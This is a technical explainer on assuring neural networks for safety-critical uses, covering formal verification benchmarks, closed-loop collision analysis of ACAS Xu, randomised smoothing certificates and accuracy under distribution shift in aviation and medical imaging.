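A perception contract sets a limit on perception error, which avoids the need to define a runway in pixels. It might require the camera's estimate of the aircraft's position to be within five metres of the true position when visibility is above three kilometres. Control engineers then prove that the aircraft lands safely whenever the contract holds, and testers measure how often it holds. The safety argument is only as strong as those measurements, but they concern a stated error under stated conditions.

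NASA's tool Prophecy derives contracts from the network itself. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, NASA researcher Brat explains that Prophecy infers a region of inputs in which the network probably always gives a certain output, and then tries to prove that it does. Such a contract describes what the network does, which may be wrong, so an engineer still has to compare it with what the network should do. Brat also noted that NASA's tool for writing formal requirements needed an extension to handle probabilities, which a camera requirement would naturally include (e.g. "detect the runway on 99.9% of approaches").

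### Small regions and many inputs

EASA's MLEAP project concluded that most provable robustness properties are local. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for example, tests whether networks that recognise indoor objects give the same answer when a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays the same for 93 of 100 images and found counterexamples for six. The vibration of an aircraft would move a camera much further than the benchmark does.

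Dividing a whole operational design domain into boxes is even less practical for pixels than for operating parameters. If a tool only halves the range of each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, the number of boxes has 925 digits.

The best results for whole input domains come from networks with few inputs. In a benchmark of control tasks with two to six inputs, each property covers every state within set limits. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. For a network that takes camera images, a generator can reduce the number of inputs, but the result then depends on the generator.

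### Rounding errors and faulty tools

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each. An output that was proved to stay just below a limit may therefore exceed it when the network runs on the aircraft.

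This has caused trouble in the competition. The organisers used to accept a counterexample that broke the condition to within a small tolerance, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both be marked correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output breaks the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results may still depend on how a computer runs the network.

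Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a stricter bound than the requirement. If the requirement is y ≤ 0.3 and rounding can change the output by at most 0.01, a proof of y ≤ 0.29 is enough. They still have to show that the 0.01 limit holds on the aircraft's own processor. Some tools include rounding errors in their bounds. The French tool PyRAT, which came third, does so on ordinary processors, although it can also use GPUs for large networks.

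The tools can be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The worst had 955 such results, which its developer attributed to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck had none.

A false proof is harder to notice than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. On most benchmarks, the organisers discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the small transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. A false proof could easily go unnoticed on this benchmark because its creators had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, although it may be better at this task.

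Proof checking is the most promising remedy. The verification tool records every split it made and the calculation that settled each branch, and a much simpler program checks the record. For the two-ReLU network, the record would contain two cases with a line of arithmetic each. A bug in the search then cannot produce a false proof unless the checker is also wrong. Researchers have published work on such proofs since 2022, but Ladner and colleagues still call requiring them in the competition a longer-term goal. A checker that assumes exact arithmetic also doesn't solve the rounding problem.

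### From the network to the aircraft

Each ACAS Xu condition concerns a single piece of advice, but the system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the situation. The network might recommend a left turn and then a right turn, each sensible at the time, that together leave the drone on its original course. Proving that the drone avoids collisions therefore requires closed-loop verification, which analyses the network together with the movement of both aircraft.

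Bak and Tran did this for the ACAS Xu networks by working backwards from a collision:

1. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided all such situations into small groups.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, for each possible turn.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept only the ones in which the advice would have led to that turn.
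4. They repeated this until no earlier situation remained, which proves the group unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart. In the second case, the system could have started from a safe distance and still ended in a collision.

To make step 3 possible, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that each set of situations contained a finite number of inputs. They could then run the networks on every input. This method works for any type of network, and engineers could repeat it on the aircraft's own processor, which would remove the doubt about rounding inside the network. It is practical only with few input variables, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each one added.

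The analysis made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran still found collisions, and they confirmed them in the original system, which doesn't round its inputs to a grid. Years of proofs about individual pieces of advice had not ruled out these collisions. With tighter limits on the drone's speed, Bak and Tran could prove the version with rounded inputs safe. The networks come from an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence against later versions of ACAS Xu, and designers can also keep the original table as a backup.

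Other tools work forwards from a set of possible states. They bound the network's output for every state in the set, use the equations of motion to calculate a new set that contains every state the system could reach, and repeat the process for the next time step. Each bound is slightly too wide, and the excess can accumulate until the set includes unsafe states that the real system never reaches.

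*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 benchmarks. All four proved that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts braking. In another benchmark, VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. Two tools proved this for an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always accelerates at the middle of the permitted range, but not if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer.

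Some problems remain difficult even at this scale. To verify five seconds of a small drone's flight, the tool CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach found a proof only after shrinking the range of each starting position and speed a hundredfold. No tool could prove that a spacecraft approaching another stays below its speed limit for 40 seconds, although simulations suggested that it does.

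Training can also make verification faster. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but just over two seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Overall, though, the tools proved and refuted almost the same problems as in 2025. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs.

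## Statistical certificates from added noise

Exact verification analyses a network's arithmetic, which becomes impractical for large image models. Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority answer, and uses statistics to certify that no small change to the input can alter that majority. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses.

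### From a vote to a radius

Suppose x is a photograph with colour values from 0 to 1, and f is any image classifier. A developer certifies the majority answer as follows.

1. Add random noise to every colour value in x, using a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Make about 100 noisy copies this way and run f on each. Call the most common answer A.
2. Make a larger set of fresh copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often f answers A. Reusing the first copies would bias the count in A's favour.
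3. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that f answers A on a random noisy copy. At 99.9% confidence, the calculation gives too high a bound at most once in 1,000 attempts.
4. If p is no more than one half, issue no certificate. Otherwise, calculate the radius R:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. The majority answer remains A for any change whose total size, again the square root of the summed squares, is smaller than the radius R. The certificate covers only the majority vote, so a single run of f without noise may still be easy to fool.

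The general formula also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. This simplified version assumes the worst case, in which every vote against A goes to a single other class.

The result holds because the noisy copies form a round cloud of points centred on x, and an attacker who adds a change d moves the whole cloud by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so f can't return A almost everywhere in one and almost nowhere in the other. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible arrangement of outputs is a flat boundary at right angles to d, with A on the near side and the rival class on the far side. If A covers a share p of the old cloud, this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. If the attacker moves the centre by less than that, the centre and more than half of the cloud stay on A's side.

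The argument does not depend on how f works, so it holds for a model of any size. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from p alone, because for any larger change, some model with the same p would give a different majority answer.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f answers "runway" on 99,100 of 100,000 copies. Then p is 0.99 and R is 1.16. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over them, each value changes by 1.16/√150,528 = 0.003, which is less than one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. The added noise is far larger, with a standard deviation of about 127 levels.

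### The price of a larger radius

Even if all n copies get the same answer, the developer can conclude only that p is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. The table gives the resulting limits for α = 0.001, assuming f takes one millisecond per copy.

| Copies, all in agreement | Largest radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 10 seconds |
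| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 100 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ | 17 minutes |

Measured times are similar or longer. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 691 seconds for one tiny CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

Increasing σ also enlarges the radius, but more noise hides more of the image, so models need training to cope with it. In tests by Lin and colleagues with σ = 0.5, the majority answer of an ordinarily trained model was right on 0.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 56.5% after training on noisy images.

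*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes the method unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more copies. But when all copies agree, the number needed for a given radius grows only with ln(1/α), so lowering the error rate α from one in 1,000 to one in a billion takes three times as many. A false certificate also does harm only if someone finds a change that it wrongly rules out.

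### Denoisers and results on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images for which the majority answer is correct and the certificate extends to at least that radius. The largest gain since 2019 came from diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) placed a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier, so that each noisy copy is denoised before it is classified. The proof holds for any classifier f, including the denoiser and classifier combined, so neither needs retraining.

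Image generators normally remove noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which leaves the picture blurry but mostly faithful to the original. When they used many steps, the denoiser tended to add false details, which sometimes turned the object into something else. They suspect that false details also explain why their method loses its advantage at large radii, where the noise is heaviest.

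In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the denoiser's most misleading outputs, which they found with a gradient attack like the one in adversarial training. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass.

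| Method | Noisy copies per image | Test images | Certified at radius 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, largest model | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The last row has the highest figures but the weakest evidence, because it is based on 100 images. The 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure runs from about 64% to 82%. At radius 0.5, the lead over an earlier way of adapting the classifier was six images.

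Denoising takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. When Lei and colleagues reran the method with a smaller classifier, it took nearly four minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. A more elaborate denoising method took 52 minutes. Their own largest model took 101 seconds, with ten times as many noisy copies as either denoising method. A smaller model of theirs took six seconds with 10,000 copies and certified 62.6% at radius 0.5.

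Each figure in the table also comes from the noise level that gives the best result at that radius, but a working system can use only one noise level. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1% at radius 0.5 but nothing at 1.0, because the largest radius they can certify with 10,000 noisy copies is 3.2σ, or 0.8. With σ = 1.0, they certify 29.5% at radius 2.0 but only 50% at 0.5.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second model to pick the noise level for each image, and certifies that choice too. This adds about 60% to the computation. On ImageNet, the system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17% at radius 2.0. The best fixed noise level for each radius did better (64.4% and 24%), but no single fixed level matched the system at both radii.

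These radii are small even by the standards of adversarial training. The leading ImageNet model's 62.1% is unproven, but it applies to changes with a total size of up to about 6.1, several times larger than any radius in the table.

### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

*RRISE* (2026) describes methods that use fewer noisy copies for easy images or reuse results from related models. These methods still have to run the model on noisy copies of each new input, which takes too long for many real-time uses.

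In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of the sampling with a test that approves an answer using one run of the model, on top of the 50 runs needed to find the majority answer. They tune the test on ordinary images from the intended use. At a radius of 0.14, it approved 56% of ImageNet images, while full sampling certified 70%.

The guarantee is only an average. In the long run, at most 5% of all inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their answer, but these could all be inputs of one kind. Like a generalisation bound, the guarantee fails under distribution shift. It could help a service that filters millions of photographs, but a 5% limit is far too loose for a safety-critical component.

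Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a mathematical approximation of how the model would respond. This cuts the time for the tiny image on the Raspberry Pi from 691 seconds to 1.4. However, the 99.9% confidence applies to sampling from the approximation and doesn't cover the approximation's error, which may be large. On CIFAR-10, they report 83.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 for a model trained without noise. But when they ran such a model on real noisy copies, the majority answer was right on only 8.4% of images. An assessor should ask for a check against direct sampling before accepting these certificates.

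### Certificates for attacked inputs

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that certificates of any kind yet make deployed models secure. Their first objection is that an attacked input can receive a certificate as easily as a clean one. If an attacker has already made the model mistake a motorway for a runway, the certificate shows only that further small changes won't alter the wrong answer. They give the example of a model that returns the same answer with probability 0.75 whatever the input. With σ = 0.5, every picture would get a certificate with a radius of 0.34.

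A certificate can't detect an attack, but Zargarbashi and colleagues explain why it can still be useful. If the received image has a certified radius of 1.16 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the original lies within the certified region, because distance is the same in both directions. The original would have gotten the same answer, so the attack made no difference. A wrong answer would then be an ordinary mistake, which accuracy tests measure.

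Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for an attacker who stays within the limit, so their objection depends on whether attackers have to stay within it. The defender sees only the received image and can't measure how far it is from the original. Someone who projects a picture onto a runway has no reason to keep the change below 1.16.

They also warn that an attacker can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend showing them only to trusted users. Restricting access is easy, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the certificates anyway. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also push the vote close to a tie, so that the system declines to answer. For a landing aid, frequent refusals may be nearly as disruptive as errors.

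### Choosing between methods

The second objection is that users have no clear criteria for choosing a certification method. Researchers rarely compare how much time, memory and parallel computing the methods need in a way that helps users choose, and they mostly test on the same few image collections. A radius of 2 also means little to users who don't know how far apart the classes are in their own data. The ImageNet results above are hard to compare because they use test sets of 100 to 1,000 images and different numbers of noisy copies. The annual verification competition does not include randomised smoothing.

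For a specific use, a good criterion is certified accuracy on the user's own images, at the radius the threat model requires and within the time available. Choosing the radius is harder. If a requirement states that the answer must stay the same when each colour value changes by up to one brightness level, the total change to a 224×224 image can reach 1.52. Carlini and colleagues certify 38.1% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5, so their model would fail any demanding version of this requirement. A requirement about fog or a dirty lens has no useful equivalent radius, and better comparisons between methods wouldn't provide one.

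### The word "guaranteed"

Cullen and colleagues' third objection is that words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" may persuade organisations to neglect other protection, which they call security theatre. They consider the argument that partial protection is better than none, but think complacency could cancel out the benefit. They argue this partly by analogy with privacy technology and don't measure how users of certified models behave, so the size of the effect is unknown.

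The best remedy is to state the whole claim. For Carlini and colleagues' result, the claim is that on 71.1% of 1,000 test images the majority answer is right and no change smaller than 0.5 alters it, with at most a 0.1% chance of error per image. Few readers would mistake this for general protection against attack. An assurance case needs this detail anyway, so customers who see only the word "certified" in a brochure are more likely to be misled.

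### Running the computation offline

Computing time matters less when nobody is waiting for the answer. A hospital that reads 500 scans a day could certify each one in 100 seconds and finish within 14 hours on one GPU. The noisy copies can be processed independently, so 100 GPUs would do the same work in about eight minutes. The noise might still hide a faint tumour.

Developers can also certify a test set before a system enters service. For 15,000 independent runway images, this would take 17 days on one GPU or about four hours on 100 GPUs. Developers could then estimate, to within about one percentage point, how often the camera system's output is both correct and certifiably stable on images from the same distribution. Engineers could repeat the test after rounding the model's parameters to run on the aircraft's computer, without constructing a new proof.

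The aircraft would still have to use the noisy vote, because the certificates don't apply to the model without it. Voting needs far fewer copies than certification. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, which is slightly too slow for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, though newer hardware would be faster. The system gave no answer for 12% of images. Using 1,000 copies reduced that to 4% but took more computation per image.

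Random noise can also make the system give different answers for the same picture on two runs, which complicates testing for a regulator used to repeatable software. Fixing the noise in advance would make the system repeatable, but an attacker who learned the noise could use it to design a change to the picture that fools the system.

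## Keeping accuracy when conditions change

Accuracy can fall without any attacker when the hospital, season or camera changes. These shifts alter every image, usually by much more than the tiny changes that a certificate for one image covers. Researchers who study distribution shift look for ways to limit the loss of accuracy.

### Kinds of shift

The data can change in three ways between training and use:

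- The inputs change (covariate shift). An airline starts flying to snowy airports, so the camera's pictures look different, but a picture of a runway still shows a runway.
- The frequency of outcomes changes (label shift). Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, although each case looks the same on an X-ray as in summer.
- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes (concept shift). Doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, so the same patient record now has a different right answer.

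A move to a new hospital can bring all three at once.

A lower disease rate alone cuts the share of correct alarms, as the rarity of launchers did for the military detector described earlier. Let r be the share of patients who have the disease, s the share of those patients for whom the model raises an alarm, and f the share of healthy patients for whom it does so. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are correct is

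s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

Suppose a model raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have a disease and 5% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 82% of alarms are correct. In general screening, where 1% have it, 15% of alarms are correct.

Developers who know the new disease rate can correct the model's probabilities without retraining. They convert each probability to odds and multiply by the ratio of the new disease odds to the old. A patient with an estimated probability of 80% at the clinic has odds of 4:1. The disease odds fall from 1:4 to 1:99, so developers multiply the patient's odds by about 0.04 and get a probability of 14%. This works only if the original estimates were accurate and nothing else has changed. After a concept shift, developers need newly labelled data, because they can't tell from unlabelled images that the right answers have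 changed.

### How far accuracy falls

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which the training and test examples come from different real sources. One contains about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to decide whether each shows a tumour. Networks trained on images from three of the hospitals were right on 93.2% of new images from those hospitals but 70.3% of images from another, where guessing would score about 50%. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the test and found a similar drop, from 96.6% at the training hospitals to 78.7% and 67.3% at two others.

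In another collection, networks classify land use from satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. In the region of the world where accuracy was lowest, it was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% when the training data included some of the later images. Both figures come from tests on later images, so the difference can't be due to those images being harder. The hospital comparison lacks this control, so some of its drop in accuracy may be due to harder slides.

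Koh and colleagues built WILDS from datasets where shifts in conditions reduce accuracy. They left out several where accuracy barely changed, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places. WILDS is therefore good evidence of how large a fall in accuracy can be, but not of how often one happens.

### Training methods and how they work

Ordinary training pools the data from all sources and minimises the average loss. Most remedies change either the data or the loss.

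In data augmentation, developers alter the training images but keep the labels, for example by cropping the images, shifting their colours or adding artificial fog. If hospitals use different amounts of dye on tissue samples, random colour changes stop a model from relying on one hospital's shade. Augmentation helps only if the alterations resemble the later change in conditions, and it does harm if they remove useful information, such as a colour that indicates disease.

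Robustness to artificial corruption may not carry over to natural changes in data. Koh and colleagues cite work showing that training on artificially blurred images helped with real blurry photographs. But they also cite models that resisted artificial corruption but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection while consistently reducing it on satellite images.

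A second approach trains the model to ignore the source of its data. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a simple classifier turns the features into an answer. Developers add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = average loss + λ · (difference between sources)

The CORAL method measures how much features differ between data sources by comparing their averages and how they vary together in each source. DANN trains a second network to predict the source from the features, and trains the network that produces the features to make that prediction fail. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between sources.

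Methods that match features across data sources can remove information a model needs. In the pneumonia study described earlier, the disease was far more common at one hospital than at another. Any feature that detects pneumonia will have different averages at the two hospitals, so a penalty on that difference pushes the network to discard the feature. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that such methods can also match a misleading cue, such as the background, instead of the object.

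A third approach, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the loss of the worst group rather than the average:

minimise over f: max over groups g of E_g[loss(f(x), y)]

The algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Developers have to know what the groups are, and the algorithm can't give more weight to a hospital that supplied no training data.

Koh and colleagues compared three of these methods with ordinary training. One task in the table is detecting abusive online comments, scored by accuracy on the demographic group where the model was least accurate.

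| Task | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Land use, worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Abusive comments, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

All three helped with the comments, where the training data contained every group. None helped with a new hospital, but the hospital results varied by six to eight points between training runs, so it is uncertain how the three rank there.

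### Choosing a model without data from the new site

Researchers call each source of data a domain, which is different from an operational design domain. Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains so that it does well on another that supplied no training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for this task, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image collections. In one collection, a network might learn from paintings, cartoons and sketches and then have to classify photographs.

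Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. On four datasets, ordinary training also beat the best previously published results for specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this partly to larger networks, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, which might improve the specialised methods too.

The DomainBed experiments also exposed a problem with tuning. Developers normally choose a method's settings, such as the weight λ, using validation data that resemble the test data, but they have no such data for a new hospital. In one DomainBed test, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label, but differently in each domain. When the researchers chose settings using data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training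 58.5%. The search had produced much better models, but identifying them required data from the test domain, which were supposed to be unavailable.

Later work found that specialised methods don't always tie with ordinary training. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several sensors, such as video and sound. They describe the gains from specialised methods as marginal. That description fits their results on judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, better than their results on diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. But the method that did best on kitchen videos with sound did slightly worse than ordinary training on the motors, so a developer couldn't have known which method to pick. Networks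 trained on data from the new operating conditions reached 99.9% on the motor task.

### Predicting accuracy after a shift

For some shifts, the familiar test score is a good guide to the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy before and after various shifts. They found a nearly straight line after applying Φ⁻¹, the function that randomised smoothing uses to turn a share of votes into a radius:

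Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model that scores 95% on familiar data would score 87.5% on the new data, and one that scores 99% would score 94.8%. On the satellite images in WILDS, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between models. Neural networks and much simpler methods lay on the same lines, and more training data from the same source moved a model along its line rather than above it.

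There is no such line for the hospital data. Models that scored 95% at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Strong augmentation narrowed this range but did not eliminate it. Random noise in images also weakened the relation. In a simplified mathematical model, the relation can also fail to hold if an attacker who knows the models chooses the shift. A developer who finds a line for one kind of change therefore can't assume there is one for another kind.

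### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer one explanation for such differences. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on the ordinary test. Which of these models the developers get then depends on chance.

In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, was more accurate on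 damaged images, but its accuracy still varied far more on them than on ordinary ones.

Ten versions of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease also performed similarly on the standard test but varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. The extra variation was larger than would be expected just from having fewer of those photographs. Ten versions of a skin-disease classifier varied in accuracy on some skin types, though D'Amour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

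EASA's analysis of training stability would reveal such differences only if applicants compared the models on unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary ones. Developers who retrain a model, even on the same images with a new random seed, need to repeat the stress test.

Developers can sometimes compare models without labels from the new site by checking how often separately trained models agree there. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ways to predict accuracy after a shift. The agreement method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy on microscope images from new experiments. Even the top-ranked model may be unsafe, though, because a ranking only shows how the models compare with each other.

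### Large pretrained models

Most of the 2020 results come from networks that are small by current standards. Developers now often start from a model such as CLIP, which was trained on at least 400 million captioned images from the web to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by choosing the best-fitting caption, such as "a photo of a dog".

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) repeated the DomainBed comparison on five of its datasets, starting from a CLIP model. They also split the test images by how well the pretrained model already associated each one with its correct label.

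| Further training | All images | Well learned in pretraining | Poorly learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

For these models, ordinary training no longer matches the best specialised methods. It even made the pretrained model six points worse, because the model lost some of what it had learned. CLIPood limits this loss by keeping the model close to its pretrained version. Part of CLIPood's lead may come from tuning, since Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's creators recommended instead of searching for new ones. In medical imaging, *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) similarly found that training a pretrained model further worked less well than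 a method that left it unchanged.

The last column shows the limits of pretraining. CLIPood trails a model trained on the test domain by 19 points on poorly learned images and by six points on the others. On photographs from wildlife cameras, it scores 58.5%, while a model trained on the same cameras scores 92.4%.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether CLIP does well on drawings because it generalises or because its training data included millions of them. They built a classifier to sort web images, kept 57 million natural photographs and trained a CLIP model on those alone. It scored 17.8% on drawings, paintings and similar pictures. A model trained on an equally large random sample of web images, which included such pictures, scored 39.6%. The first model did slightly better on natural photographs.

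Much of the apparent robustness to new conditions therefore came from training on similar conditions. Even so, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on several styles improved accuracy on a style left out of the training data. But web images presumably include few infrared pictures of missile launchers, so military developers should expect less benefit than these benchmarks suggest.

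Even large models can rely on misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), further training two vision-language models on varied examples of such cues helped them resist cues they had not encountered, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary images.

### Pretrained models for tissue samples

Several groups have pretrained large models on tissue slides, so hospitals allow a more direct test. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve of these models with older networks and found that they consistently handled both image damage and new domains better. Medium-sized models did as well as larger ones, or better.

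However, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models and found that all of them still strongly encode which hospital a slide came from. When the models misclassified a cancer type, they tended to confuse it with other types from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later study of 20 models, in which none was fully robust. Standardising the slides' colours and correcting the features for each hospital did not eliminate the fall in performance. The likely cause is pretraining without labels, which, according to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), rewards a model for capturing any recurring pattern, including one that comes from the dye or the scanner.

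A shift can also make a model's confidence misleading. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Developers often improve calibration by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on validation data. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested classifiers built on eight pretrained models. The tests included 20 transfers between five hospitals that used the same definition of a tumour. In those transfers, more labelled data from the first hospital generally improved calibration at the second. In other transfers, where the meaning of the labels also changed, more data often made calibration worse.

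The effect of more data on calibration depended on how well the classifier worked at the new site. If its AUC there was below about 0.85, more data worsened calibration in 86–88% of cases, compared with 1–8% above that level. When the transfer failed, a temperature chosen at the first site made the confidence figures worse. The 0.85 threshold may not hold for other kinds of classifier. Even if it does, a hospital needs its own labelled cases to find out whether its classifier meets it.

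### Adapting the model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled images that arrive in service. Some methods recalculate the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal values, so that a darker scanner no longer throws them off. Others adjust the model to lower the entropy of its answers:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the probability the model gives to class k. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts all of it on one. Lowering entropy makes the model's predictions more confident, which helps if its initial predictions are mostly right but reinforces its mistakes if they are mostly wrong.

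In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 such methods for CLIP and similar models on 15 datasets. Newer methods improved little on the early ones, and methods that raised accuracy often made the models less trustworthy.

Adaptation also conflicts with EASA's current proposal, which requires the approved model to stay frozen. Two aircraft that leave the factory with identical software would have different models after a month of flying different routes, and the test evidence would no longer apply to either. Offline retraining avoids this conflict, as does an update plan approved in advance, like those used for medical devices, but then the model can't adapt to fog during its first flight in fog.

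### Evidence for a new site

Unlike a certificate, which states the perturbations it covers, the methods in this section don't come with a list of the shifts they cover. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that each method assumes something stays the same across domains, and that nobody can test this assumption beforehand. An applicant therefore can't satisfy a requirement about "foreseeable conditions" by naming the training method.

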